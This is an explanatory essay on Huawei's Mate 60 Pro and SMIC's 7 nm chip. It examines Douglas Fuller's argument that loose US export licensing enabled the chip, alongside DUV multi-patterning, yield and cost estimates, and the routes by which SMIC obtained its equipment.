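# Douglas Fuller on Huawei's Mate 60 and SMIC's 7-Nanometer Chip

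## The phone, the chip and the American controls

The Chinese telecommunications company Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro smartphone in late August 2023. Its processor was made in a Chinese factory and belonged to a generation of chip technology that American export controls were meant to keep from China. The phone's release started an argument over whether the controls had failed and, if so, why.

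Douglas Fuller, a political scientist at Copenhagen Business School who studies the Chinese chip industry, discussed the Mate 60 in interviews from September 2023 and explained his view at length in an article that November. He argued that the US government had licensed sales of chipmaking equipment too loosely, and that SMIC still needed foreign machines.

### The launch and the teardown

The China Project's *Huawei’s latest smartphone defies U.S. export restrictions* (2023) reports that Huawei opened online orders on Tuesday 29 August and that its shops across China began selling the phone the following Sunday. The 512-gigabyte version cost 6,999 yuan, about $960. Huawei did little of the usual marketing. The specifications on the box described a 4G phone, according to TRT World's *Chip wars*, but tests soon showed download speeds that only 5G could explain. This was notable because American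 restrictions had kept 5G out of Huawei's recent phones.

US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department runs the export controls, was visiting China that week. The China Project thought the timing might be a veiled signal to Washington, but Lim (2023), in *Why U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo is calling Huawei’s new phone*, attributed it to coincidence. In early October Raimondo told a Senate committee that the reports about the chip were "incredibly disturbing".

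Those reports were based on the work of TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronic products apart to find out how they were built. It examined the phone for Bloomberg within days of the launch. Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or process, in nanometers (nm, billionths of a meter), with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. The number does not give the size of any one part, so analysts have to identify the generation from several measurements. TechInsights measured the spacing of the transistor gates, of the thin silicon fins beneath them and of the lowest layers of wiring. The spacings were smaller than those of a 14 nm chip and larger than those of a 5 nm chip, and the firm concluded that the chip was made with a 7 nm process. Other marks on the silicon indicated that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) had made it using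 N+2, the second version of its 7 nm process.

HiSilicon, Huawei's in-house chip unit, designed the phone's processor, the Kirin 9000S, and SMIC manufactured it. SMIC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs. It is the largest foundry in China, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the largest in the world.

HiSilicon's role surprised nobody who followed the industry. In late 2018 Apple and Huawei were the only companies selling phones with 7 nm processors, according to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Both designed their own chips, and TSMC made them. In 2023 SMIC, rather than TSMC, made the chip for Huawei's Mate 60.

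CSIS notes that SMIC was already selling 7 nm chips made with the first version of its process by July 2022 at the latest, and perhaps a year earlier. These chips were for mining cryptocurrency and are easier to make than a phone processor because they lack its dense blocks of on-chip memory. Specialists knew about them, but few expected SMIC to move on so soon to a complex processor for a phone on general sale, and to do it with an older kind of printing machine than the one the industry's leaders now use. Huawei's revised plans for 2023 called for large-scale use of the new chip, in about half of roughly 40 million phones.

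SMIC was still well behind the leaders. TSMC had reached mass production at 7 nm by 2018, and the iPhone Apple released a few weeks after the Mate 60 Pro had a 3 nm chip. SMIC's chip alarmed Washington because it was more advanced than American rules were supposed to allow.

### Four years of controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export controls and grants licenses. One of its main tools is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people whose activities the government considers contrary to American security or foreign policy. Suppliers need a license to send them controlled American goods and technology (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). BIS can grant these licenses, and how often it did so became central to Fuller's account of the phone.

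The United States put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019. It said Huawei had sold technology to Iran in breach of American sanctions and then obstructed the investigation, but an underlying concern was Huawei's equipment in the world's 5G networks. Officials had reason to expect a quick result, because a year earlier an American export ban had nearly destroyed ZTE, a smaller Chinese rival that relied on American chips.

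Fuller (2021) explained in *China's Counter-Strategy to American Export Controls in Integrated Circuits* why Huawei proved harder to hurt. Huawei could design its own chips, which ZTE could not do well. The listing rules, as first written, also let Huawei keep buying American-designed hardware without a license if it was made outside the United States. An American firm such as Qualcomm could design a chip at home, have TSMC make it in Taiwan and sell it to Huawei legally. TSMC could also keep making the chips that Huawei had already designed. The first listing did its damage mainly through software. Huawei's phones lost Google's app store, which mattered greatly outside China, and its engineers faced losing American chip-design programs once their current licenses ran out.

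The Trump administration closed the gap in its controls on Huawei in two steps, in May and August 2020. Under the revised rule, a foundry anywhere in the world needed an American license to make chips for Huawei if it used American equipment. In practice, this covered every advanced foundry. American firms held about half of the world market for chipmaking equipment in 2018, by Fuller's figures, and were the only suppliers for some production steps.

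Huawei had used the months of warning to stockpile chips from TSMC, but the stockpile ran down. Huawei's share of the world phone market fell from nearly 20 percent in 2020 to 4 percent in 2022. It had sold 240 million phones in 2019, but early in 2023 it told investors it hoped to sell 30 million that year.

A Chinese foundry was the obvious alternative for Huawei, but the 2020 rule covered SMIC just as it covered TSMC. In December 2020 the administration put SMIC on the Entity List, alleging that it supported China's military, which the company denied. The restrictions were narrower than those on Huawei. BIS would normally refuse a license for anything "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below, and would judge every other request on its merits. Many machines could therefore still be considered for a license, since most of those on a 10 nm line can also work on a 14 nm one.

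The refusals did cover extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the most advanced way of printing circuit patterns on silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, so the US needed the Dutch government's help. SMIC had already ordered one. The Dutch government held up the delivery at the Trump administration's request, neither approving nor refusing it. When Fuller wrote about this in early 2021, SMIC's most advanced process in mass production was 14 nm.

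On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration greatly widened the controls, from named companies to advanced chipmaking anywhere in China. For logic chips, the kind that run phones and computers, the new rules applied at 16/14 nm or better, and two types of memory chip had separate thresholds. The rules also barred American citizens and companies from helping Chinese factories make chips this advanced, which threatened SMIC's supply of new machines, spare parts, software updates and maintenance.

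Accounts of the controls' purpose differ slightly. Fuller (2023), in *Tech War or Phony War?*, described an attempt to keep China more than its usual one or two generations behind the leaders. CSIS read the policy as a more aggressive effort to push Chinese factories back to a level less advanced than 14 nm, which they had already passed. The Netherlands and Japan, whose companies sell machines that American firms do not, took some months to agree to their own controls.

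By the summer of 2023, SMIC had produced a 7 nm chip for Huawei despite the American controls. It needed an American license to make any chip for Huawei on American equipment. Its suppliers needed permission to equip even a 14 nm line, and they could expect a refusal if they asked to sell it tools required only for production at 10 nm or better.

### Fuller and what he said

Copenhagen Business School's profile page, *Douglas Fuller*, still lists him as an associate professor, the post he held when the phone came out. He earned his doctorate in political science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and taught in Hong Kong, mainland China, Britain and the United States before moving to Denmark. His book *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons* (Oxford University Press, 2016) is about Chinese firms and the politics of China's technological development. Since 2023 he has sat on a committee that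 brings Chinese and foreign chip executives together once a year. He studies companies and governments rather than engineering, and some of his evidence on the phone comes from interviews with unnamed people in the industry.

Fuller's 2021 article is a fair test of his judgment because he wrote it before anyone knew how the controls would turn out. He argued that Washington had chosen its targets well, because China was weakest in chip design software and chipmaking machines, and government money would not fix either weakness quickly. This bears directly on the Mate 60 Pro, because if China could not build the machines, it would have to get them from abroad.

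Fuller's political forecast was less accurate. He expected the Biden administration to keep the controls roughly as they were or relax them, but it greatly expanded them in October 2022. He also considered how Huawei might get advanced chips after 2020. He thought it could hide its orders to foreign foundries behind shell companies, or wait for a factory with no American equipment, which would take more than three years by even the most optimistic estimates. In 2023, Huawei instead got its chip from a Chinese foundry that used American machines.

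Fuller's name appears in a long run of press stories about the phone. These are his main statements, in order of date:

- Early September 2023, The China Project. Fuller passed on industry rumors that fewer than 10 percent of the chips were coming out usable. He said that the Chinese state was paying for the waste, which suited Huawei but was "not a smart way" to build up China's own chipmaking.
- 5 September 2023, Reuters. Kirton and Cherney (2023) quoted him as saying that the controls were "imposing high costs" on the production of restricted technology in China, and reported his view that the government was probably covering them.
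- 15 September 2023, TRT World; the date comes from Copenhagen Business School's *Media contributions*. He thought many people had not realized that SMIC had some access to advanced American equipment, or that it could still buy ASML's deep ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV, until that month.
- October 2023, The Diplomat. In an interview with Kuo, in *The State of China’s Semiconductor Industry*, he said that SMIC had very probably broken American law by using American equipment to serve Huawei without a license. He called its advanced factory "chockablock full of American equipment", and said that the phone showed how loosely Washington had been granting licenses.
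- 25 November 2023, Taipei Times (2023). The United States would now have to get much tougher on SMIC, he said, or "this policy doesn't make any sense". He also agreed with other specialists that SMIC could reach 5 nm with the machines it already owned.
- 30 November 2023, *China Leadership Monitor*. *Tech War or Phony War?*, his fullest treatment, called the chip "a direct result of loose licensing" and considered what stricter enforcement might do to SMIC.

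In the first week, Fuller talked about waste and who was paying for it. From the middle of September he talked mostly about machines and the officials who had let SMIC's suppliers ship them. The two themes can conflict. If the controls were making Chinese chips ruinously expensive, they were partly working, but if SMIC could fill a factory with American equipment, they were hardly controls at all.

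## Making a 7-nanometer chip with older machines: tools, yield and cost

SMIC made the Kirin 9000S without an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine. It used deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion lithography, an older way of printing circuits, and printed the densest layers in several passes. TSMC and Intel had already made chips of this class without EUV, so the method was not new. The dispute in 2023 was over yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, because yield largely determines what each chip costs.

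### The limit of a single exposure

A factory builds chips in layers on a round silicon wafer, usually 300 mm across. For each layer, it deposits a thin film, covers the film with a light-sensitive coating, and shines light onto the coating through a patterned plate called a mask. It then develops the coating, which removes part of it, and etches away the film exposed underneath. Fuller says an advanced chip can go through hundreds of these cycles.

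The smallest feature that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which ASML gives as:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

CD is the critical dimension, the width of the narrowest line. λ is the wavelength of the light, and NA is the numerical aperture, which measures how much light the lens can collect. k1 covers many other features of the manufacturing process and cannot physically go below 0.25.

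DUV immersion machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nm. A film of water between the lens and the wafer allows a larger numerical aperture than air would, and ASML's best DUV machines reach 1.35. With k1 at 0.25, the formula gives a minimum of 35.7 nm, though the practical limit is about 38 nm. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm. The same calculation gives about 6 nm for ASML's most advanced EUV machines, which have a numerical aperture of 0.55.

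The k1 factor also caused a gap in the American controls of October 2022. The controls set a resolution threshold of 45 nm, which should have caught DUV immersion machines. But Fuller explains in a footnote that the rules fixed k1 at 0.35. This gave the machines a calculated resolution of 50 nm, so they escaped the controls.

Chips contain rows of parallel lines separated by gaps. The pitch is the width of one line plus one gap, so if neither can be narrower than 38 nm, the pitch cannot be smaller than 76 nm. SMIC's N+2 process needed much smaller pitches, which a single DUV exposure cannot print. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a later Huawei processor and compared SMIC's newer N+3 process with N+2. Their comparison implies that N+2's transistor gates have a pitch of about 63 nm and its lowest wiring layers have pitches of about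 40 to 44 nm.

### Printing a layer in several passes

Factories get around the limit with multi-patterning. In the simplest version, they split a dense pattern across two or more masks and print them one after another, so that each new set of lines falls in the gaps left by the last.

Another version, spacer patterning, needs only one exposure to double the number of lines:

1. The factory prints temporary lines, far enough apart for DUV light to handle.
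2. It deposits a thin film over them.
3. It etches the film back until only the film on the sides of the lines remains.
4. It removes the temporary lines, which leaves two thin lines in place of each original one.
5. It uses the thin lines as a stencil to etch the layer beneath.

Further masks then cut the lines to length. Doubling reduces a 76 nm pitch to 38 nm, which is just small enough for the tightest wiring on N+2. Doubling twice gives four lines for each original one. Ahmad and Wagner worked out that N+3 makes its silicon fins this way, starting with lines 128 nm apart and ending with fins 32 nm apart.

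Every additional exposure takes up time on the factory's most expensive machines. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) assumed that each wafer on SMIC's 7 nm line needed 60 exposures and that one machine could do about 165 an hour, half of what ASML advertised for its latest model. At that rate a machine finishes 2.75 wafers an hour, and the 15 machines they expected in SMIC's first 7 nm factory could process nearly 30,000 wafers a month if they never stopped. With 80 exposures per wafer, the same machines could process about 22,000.

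The passes also have to line up. A small error in overlay, the accuracy with which one printed pattern sits on another, can join two wires that should be separate or break a connection. When a factory splits one layer over several masks, the parts of that layer can be misaligned with each other as well as with the layers above and below. Spacer patterning avoids some of this because the film forms against lines already in place, but the cutting masks still have to be aligned accurately. Each extra round of depositing, etching and cleaning also adds a chance that a particle or an uneven film will ruin a chip.

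Patel and colleagues estimated that the extra passes needed to make a 5 nm chip without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography was only about 30 percent of the cost of processing a wafer, so the total would rise by about 20 percent. A 7 nm chip is less dense and should need fewer extra passes. The risk that these passes spoil chips is a much larger problem than their direct cost.

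In *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*, Dick James of TechInsights called DUV perfectly capable of 7 nm work, though with longer production times and probably lower yields. But according to Patel and colleagues, TSMC used the same family of ASML machines to make more than 100,000 wafers a month on its first 7 nm process, at very high yields. Intel also used them for its equivalent process. A low yield at SMIC would therefore need some explanation besides the type of lithography machine, such as less experience or poorer access to other equipment and to the suppliers' engineers.

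### Process control

Fuller's two long texts from the autumn of 2023, the interview with Kuo and the *China Leadership Monitor* article, contain no yield figure. They discuss yield in terms of process control equipment, which checks wafers as they move through the factory. Inspection machines look for defects, and metrology machines measure whether each step has stayed within its very narrow limits. If the factory cannot detect that a step has drifted, it may spend weeks more processing wafers that are already spoiled.

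Fuller told Kuo that metrology equipment "directly impacts the yield rates of fabrication", which is why chipmakers hesitate to try new suppliers. He said Chinese firms had made very little progress beyond simple jobs such as inspecting wafers before production starts, and he thought the established firms' lead was likely to last. KLA, an American maker of metrology machines, uses data from its customers' advanced factories to make the machines more precise, but a Chinese rival without such customers doesn't have that data.

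This explains why SMIC depended on foreign suppliers, but it does not show that SMIC's yield was low in 2023. Fuller himself described SMIC's advanced factory as full of American equipment, and Patel and colleagues listed KLA among the companies selling China almost every tool they offered. If SMIC had good foreign measuring machines when it made the Kirin 9000S, a lack of them cannot have lowered its yield. The argument is stronger as a forecast of what would happen if SMIC lost access to new machines, parts and servicing.

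### What Fuller said about yield

Fuller had written about the method before TechInsights confirmed what was in the phone. On 30 August 2023, the day after Huawei opened online orders for the Mate 60 Pro, he published a policy brief for the Danish Institute for International Studies (DIIS), *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*. It discussed an earlier 7 nm chip from SMIC. Every industry expert he had spoken to in China believed that SMIC had made that chip using multiple exposures on older DUV machines. Fuller wrote that such a process had "very low yields". That may have been true of SMIC, but the claim conflicts with TSMC's experience if applied to DUV in general.

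The only number Fuller gave was a rumored yield of less than 10 percent, which he mentioned to The China Project a few days later. He did not give the rumor's source or present the figure as his own estimate, and he did not repeat it in either of the long texts.

He was more careful in VOA's *China's Propaganda Victory Over US Sanctions*, also from September. He said that making a chip that works and making millions of them at yields that do not bankrupt a company are "two very, very different things". He saw no evidence that SMIC could make 7 nm chips in high volume, at high yields and at a profit. This claim was easier to defend than the rumor because nobody outside the companies had shown good yields by September 2023.

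### Other estimates

SMIC had never formally announced a 7 nm process, so outsiders worked from supply-chain contacts, models and the chip itself. Their estimates differ widely.

In July 2023, before the phone came out, Donnie Teng of the Japanese bank Nomura estimated the yield at about 50 percent. In Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield*, he distinguishes, much as Fuller does, between a chip that is available and one that is commercially ready. *Huawei's new chip breakthrough likely to trigger closer US scrutiny* (Kirton and Cherney, 2023) reported in early September that some research firms forecast a yield below 50 percent, against an industry norm of 90 percent or more, and expected this to limit shipments to between 2 and 4 million chips. CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip*, from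 the same month, said the yield could be as low as 15 percent.

Alan Estevez, who ran BIS, also called SMIC's process "low-yield" before a House committee in 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Chinese chip maker SMIC ‘potentially’ broke US law*. He gave no figure, and he was defending controls that his own agency had written.

Patel and colleagues disagreed with all of this, writing on 12 September 2023 that SMIC's yield was good and that the 10 percent figure was "nonsense". Sources in China had told them that the process had a defect density of about 0.14 (conventionally counted per square centimeter), roughly twice that of TSMC's N5 and N6 processes. They also cited TechInsights' published images, in which the parts of the chip looked clean and even, and users' tests, which suggested that performance varied little from one phone to the next. A chipmaker with poor yields often relaxes its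 standards so that more chips pass, which makes the finished devices vary more.

Neither piece of physical evidence is strong. The chips inside phones are the ones that passed testing, so they can look clean and behave alike even if the factory discarded most of the chips on each wafer. Relaxing the standards also makes most sense for a company that has to watch its costs, and the question was whether Huawei had to. Patel and colleagues conceded that their evidence was not bulletproof and that they did not know how many working chips failed the speed and power tests. SemiAnalysis was also arguing that the controls had failed, and high yields would support that argument.

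Later estimates fall between the extremes. LaPedus, in *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, quoted two in mid-2025. Krish Sankar of the investment bank TD Cowen thought that yields had been under 40 percent at the launch and had since risen to between 60 and 70 percent. The consultant Sam Wang calculated that SMIC could achieve yields of 25 to 46 percent on three Huawei chips, a phone processor and two AI chips. Sankar's figures came from checks with suppliers and Wang's from a model with its own assumptions, so the two do not measure quite the same thing. Sankar also estimated SMIC's 7 nm capacity at about 20,000 wafers a month, of which Huawei had roughly 15,000. That total was well below the 30,000 that Patel and colleagues had thought SMIC could easily reach.

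### What the yield does to the price

The following example, which is not Fuller's, illustrates how much these differences matter. A 300 mm wafer has the area of about 661 phone processors of 107 mm² each, but about 65 are lost at the round edge, leaving roughly 596 candidates. If a wafer costs the same to process regardless of yield, the cost of each good chip depends only on how many of the 596 work.

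| Yield | Good chips per wafer | Cost of a good chip (at 90% yield = 1) | Who gave a figure near this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 9.0 | Rumor repeated by Fuller, September 2023 ("less than") |
| 15% | 89 | 6.0 | CSIS, September 2023 ("as low as") |
| 40% | 238 | 2.25 | TD Cowen, for the 2023 launch ("under") |
| 50% | 298 | 1.8 | Nomura, July 2023 |
| 65% | 387 | 1.4 | TD Cowen, mid-2025 (middle of its range) |
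| 86% | 513 | 1.05 | Implied by Patel and colleagues, September 2023 |
| 90% | 536 | 1.0 | Industry norm reported by Kirton and Cherney |

The 86 percent yield comes from a simple model in which defects fall at random. The yield is e^(−A × D), where A is the chip's area in square centimeters and D is the number of defects per square centimeter. With A at 1.07 and D at 0.14, this gives 86 percent. That figure still includes chips that work but are too slow or use too much power.

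Phone sales could not settle the argument. The China Project cited Chinese media reports that Huawei had sold 800,000 of the phones by 1 September. On these assumptions, that would have taken about 3,400 wafers at a 40 percent yield or about 13,400 at 10 percent. A factory that had been running for some months could have processed either number, and outsiders did not know how many wafers SMIC had used.

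Huawei's AI chips provide another check on the defect rate, because large chips suffer far more from defects. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, cited a *Financial Times* report that put their yield at about 40 percent. The main piece of silicon in these chips measures about 665 mm², according to a 2026 study by the research institute Epoch AI. In the simple model, a 40 percent yield at that size means about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, the figure SemiAnalysis had heard in 2023. TD Cowen's yield figure of 65 percent for 2025, if it applies to a chip of 107 mm², implies about 0.4 defects per square centimeter. At that density, only about 7 percent of the large chips would work.

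The two estimates cannot both be plain defect yields from the same production line. Chip designers can often sell a large AI chip with a faulty section switched off, which would raise its apparent yield. Many of the large pieces of silicon in Huawei's best AI chip of 2025 also reportedly came from TSMC. The match therefore only weakly supports SemiAnalysis's figure. Epoch AI notes that Huawei cut each piece to about 400 mm² for its 2026 chip, three years after the Mate 60, probably to improve yields as it relied more on SMIC.

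### Who pays for the waste

Huawei could not buy from TSMC, so its alternative to an expensive SMIC chip was to keep selling flagship phones without 5G. A company that could buy from TSMC would not choose SMIC, whose working chips cost more than twice as much.

The processor is also only one part of a phone that sold for about $960. Suppose a processed wafer costs $10,000. A good chip then costs about $19 at a 90 percent yield, $42 at 40 percent and $168 at 10 percent. At 40 percent, Huawei could fairly easily absorb the extra $23 per phone compared with a 90 percent yield, and might have managed without a subsidy. At 10 percent, the extra $149 would take much of the profit from the phone, so if the rumor of a yield below 10 percent was right, somebody was probably subsidizing the chips.

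Fuller thought the state was paying but did not estimate the size of the subsidy. Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics told Kirton and Cherney that Huawei could sell the phones at normal prices only because it had large resources of its own and generous subsidies. Dick James said that China could ignore the profit motive if it wanted the chips for self-sufficiency and national security. Harjani (2023), a researcher at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, doubted that even state support could sustain such costs indefinitely.

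This wasteful production also gives SMIC practice. Patel and colleagues compared Huawei with Apple, whose orders help TSMC improve each new process, and expected Huawei to do the same for SMIC. Fuller, by contrast, had called the subsidy a poor way to build up Chinese chipmaking. If TD Cowen's estimates are right, the practice did help, as yields rose from under 40 percent to about 65 percent in less than two years and the extra cost of a good chip fell from at least 125 percent to about 40 percent.

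Fuller's DIIS brief, an early defense of the controls, said their goal was to make advanced chipmaking more expensive for China, "not prevent it entirely", and that the proper test was whether China could make the chips efficiently and in quantity. By that test, the controls were working in 2023 if yields were as bad as he had heard, and they were working less well by 2025. His complaint about loose licensing does not depend on the yield. If anything, a high yield on American machines would make it more serious.

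SMIC's recent results partly answer Fuller's remark about bankruptcy. Its quarterly revenue passed $3 billion for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, and its net profit nearly tripled from a year earlier to $479.2 million, according to Luke James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Its factories were running at 93.7 percent of capacity, and it was raising prices. Any losses on the 7 nm line have therefore not stopped SMIC from making a profit. The results don't show whether the line itself makes money, because they cover the whole company, which in 2023 still earned most of its revenue from chips at 40 nm and older.

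## How SMIC got its machines, and whether the controls had failed

Fuller called the chip "a direct result of loose licensing". He meant that the American rules of October 2022, as written, were broad enough to keep most advanced equipment from SMIC, but that BIS licensed the sales anyway.

### Fuller's account of the licensing

A source close to American equipment makers told Fuller that BIS was approving licenses widely, with little regard for technical standards that should have led it to refuse them.

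SMIC also got around restrictions on its Shanghai plant, where it makes its most advanced chips, by placing orders for its older plants. BIS had restricted sales to the Shanghai plant of equipment for 10 nm and below even before October 2022. Fuller says SMIC used its older plants to order even machines that could only plausibly be used in Shanghai, so BIS should have refused the licenses.

Spare parts reached the Shanghai plant through outside vendors, some probably SMIC subsidiaries. One vendor was right beside SMIC's Beijing plant. The parts mattered because advanced machines typically need servicing at least every six months, as Fuller had written in his DIIS brief.

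The lithography machines came mostly from ASML, and the Dutch government was slow to restrict them. *Export Controls Are Only a Short-Term Solution to China’s Chip Progress* (Hogan, 2023) reports that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands agreed on controls in January 2023, but that the Dutch rules did not take effect until January 2024. Fuller was referring to this continued access when he told TRT World that many people had not realized what SMIC could still buy. In his interviews he gave September 2023 as the cut-off for ASML's machines, but by November he was giving the start of 2024, and he noted that ASML was still selling strongly to China.

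Fuller's evidence on the licenses is thin. Two footnotes cite what appears to be the same interview, on 5 September 2023, and he gives no count of applications, approvals or refusals. He cites no source for what he says about the orders placed through older plants or about the parts vendors. The only footnote there concerns a criminal investigation into one American supplier, Applied Materials.

Fuller had taken a different view in the DIIS brief of 30 August, published just before the interview. He wrote that SMIC could not get advanced DUV machines or 11 types of American equipment, and that the equipment controls had become "especially effective" as loopholes closed. The phone and the interview seem to have changed his mind within days.

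Patel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion a week after the interview. They said that BIS kept granting licenses even though SMIC's earlier 7 nm process already broke the limits. SMIC was telling suppliers that it wanted tools for 28 nm chips and then using them for 7 nm. However, they also said that most tools for 7 nm, and even 5 nm, could plausibly be used at 28 nm. If so, an official reading an application could not have known how SMIC would use the machine, and the failure was in not checking afterwards. Fuller puts more blame on the officials who approved the sales. Each account may be right about different machines, but neither identifies the models.

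BIS knew about the risk. In *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), it told a member of the public who doubted that it could control equipment once it was in China that moving a machine to a new user or use already required authorization, and that suppliers typically had staff on site. But the October 2022 rules had weakened the second of these checks. Koc and Hawkins (2024), in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*, reported for Bloomberg that Applied Materials and another American supplier, Lam Research, had begun pulling staff out of China after the rules.

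Fuller's best comparison is with YMTC, a Chinese memory-chip maker. BIS was much stricter with YMTC than with SMIC, so it could refuse licenses when it wanted to. Fuller thought this was probably because YMTC was put on the Entity List in December 2022. But SMIC had already been on the list for two years by then, so listing alone cannot explain the difference.

### The error in the lithography rule

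DUV machines escaped the American rules for a reason that had nothing to do with licensing. The October 2022 rule fixed k1, the process factor in the resolution formula, too high, at 0.35, which gave:

0.35 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 50 nm

This put the machines outside the rule's 45 nm limit. Any k1 of 0.31 or less would have brought them inside it.

Fuller took the point from Graphien, a pseudonymous author with decades of experience in the chip industry. Graphien explains in *Litho World & Commerce* that engineers use the formula the other way round. They start from the pattern they need to print and calculate k1 from it, so k1 depends on the job as well as the machine. A rule that simply limited lens size would have avoided the problem.

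Graphien attributed the error to a misunderstanding between officials and engineers. But someone Fuller interviewed alleged that industry insiders had written some of the standards so that they would not apply to any existing machine. The interviewee was talking about etching equipment. Fuller thought the lithography rule fitted the description too, although the wrong number could also have come from a misunderstanding.

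Correcting the number might not have kept the machines from SMIC. Until October 2023, the American rules generally applied to ASML's machines only if they contained more than 25 percent American content. The Dutch rules of June 2023 used a k1 of 0.25, which as written covered every immersion machine, but Graphien says that the Dutch did not enforce this part. They relied instead on a limit on overlay, which allowed ASML to keep selling its 1980Di model.

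Graphien also explains why that model was good enough for 7 nm. Factories usually let a wafer pass through any of several matched machines, which nearly doubles the overlay error compared with using one machine throughout. A factory can instead send each wafer back to the same machine for the hardest layers. It can also run the machine more slowly, measure more often, and redo any layer that comes out badly aligned. All of this costs money and reduces capacity, but SMIC could make 7 nm chips this way on machines it was allowed to buy.

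The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) still describes DUV machines as "a critical gap" in the 2022 controls, but the ban on EUV machines as a success. This supports Fuller's wider complaint about the controls but does not show that loose licensing was the cause.

### Whether SMIC broke the law

Fuller told Kuo that SMIC had probably broken American law by using American equipment for Huawei. This may seem to conflict with his complaint about licensing, because if the US government approved the sales, it is not obvious what SMIC did wrong.

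Both accusations can be true because American law controls the sale of a machine separately from its use. BIS could license a supplier to sell SMIC an etching machine for 28 nm chips, but SMIC would need another license, under the 2020 rule on Huawei, to make the Kirin 9000S with it. SMIC would need that license even for a machine it had bought freely in 2019, so the date of purchase affects only the charge against Washington.

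Fuller said only that a violation was highly likely, because he could not be sure that SMIC had no license. Estevez was in a much better position to know, because he ran BIS, the agency that grants the licenses. When Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked whether SMIC had violated the controls, Estevez answered "potentially, yes", according to Bloomberg. He would not discuss any investigation, but his answer would be strange if BIS had licensed the work. Koc and Hawkins reported that SMIC had used machines from Applied Materials and Lam Research to make the chip, which supports Fuller's charge that it used American equipment.

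Fuller told Kuo that SMIC had often obtained its American equipment in "legally dubious ways". Applied Materials later admitted to a case that fits this description. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) covers ion implanters, which change the electrical properties of a wafer. In September 2020, BIS told the company it needed a license to send these machines to SMIC. The company applied for licenses but feared losing SMIC to foreign competitors while it waited. It began shipping partly built machines from Massachusetts to South Korea, finishing and testing them there, and sending them on to SMIC.

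Applied Materials believed the work in South Korea made the machines foreign and therefore exempt from the license requirement. BIS said the company had applied a test from customs law that does not exist in the export rules. Between March 2021 and June 2022, 54 machines reached SMIC in this way. BIS also counted two attempted shipments, which brought the total value to about $126 million. BIS (2026) announced a penalty of $252 million, the second-highest it had ever imposed.

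The case shows that SMIC got American machines after it was put on the Entity List, as Fuller said. But the company turned to South Korea partly because BIS had not approved its license applications, so the case does not show that licensing was loose.

### Machines bought before October 2022

The dates are a bigger problem for Fuller's argument. SMIC was working on a 7 nm process in 2018 and 2019 and planned to start trial production at the end of 2020, according to Hutcheson (2022), in *SEMICON West. SMIC’s 7nm Chips. EUV changing Fab Economics*. Hutcheson admitted that he had not thought such a process was commercially feasible. But his firm, TechInsights, had found the cryptocurrency-mining chip by July 2022, so SMIC could make a 7 nm chip before the Biden administration introduced the rules that Fuller accused it of barely applying.

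The phone's processor was harder to make and used a newer version of the process, so SMIC might still have needed more machines for it. But some of Koc and Hawkins's sources said SMIC had obtained the American machines for the chip before October 2022. These sources are anonymous, like Fuller's, but there is more than one of them.

Sales figures in Fuller's own article also support the earlier date. Applied Materials and Lam Research sold less in China for nearly three quarters after the October 2022 rules, and their sales recovered strongly only in the third quarter of 2023. Huawei released the phone midway through that quarter. Installing a machine and processing wafers on it takes months, so few, if any, of the machines sold in that recovery could have helped make chips for the first phones. SMIC may have received licensed machines earlier in the year, but Fuller does not show that it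 did.

He had also written in the DIIS brief that, until October 2022, SMIC could use equipment from American companies even for chips below 10 nm, as long as it was made outside the United States. People in the industry told him that SMIC was getting such machines from Southeast Asia.

The largest documented group of American machines is even older. SMIC bought these 180 machines from Applied Materials between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion, and most of them needed no license. BIS says many are still running but does not say how many SMIC uses for 7 nm chips.

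SMIC could therefore have obtained machines and parts in at least six ways:

| Route | Period | Who describes it | American license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary purchases from Applied Materials | 2016–2020 | BIS | Mostly not needed |
| American companies' machines made in Southeast Asia | Until October 2022 | DIIS | Not needed, according to Fuller |
| Implanters finished in South Korea | March 2021–June 2022 | BIS | Needed but not obtained |
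| Machines ordered for older plants or older chips | Mainly after October 2022 | Fuller; Patel and colleagues | Granted, according to both |
| Spare parts from outside vendors | Mainly after October 2022 | Fuller | Unclear |
| DUV machines from ASML | Until the end of 2023 | Hogan | Generally not needed |

Only the machines ordered for older plants or older chips clearly reached SMIC because of loose licensing. Fuller's phrase "a direct result" is therefore too strong for the first Mate 60 chips. SMIC already knew how to make a 7 nm chip and probably already had most of the machines.

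Stockpiling does not explain everything. If advanced machines need servicing every six months, a line that SMIC equipped before October 2022 would have needed it at least once before the phone came out, and the new rules barred Americans from doing the work. Dutch and Japanese engineers could still service many of their own companies' machines. Fuller's account of the vendors may explain how SMIC found parts and people for the American ones. If he is right, poor enforcement helped SMIC keep the line running, even if it had bought the machines before the rules took effect.

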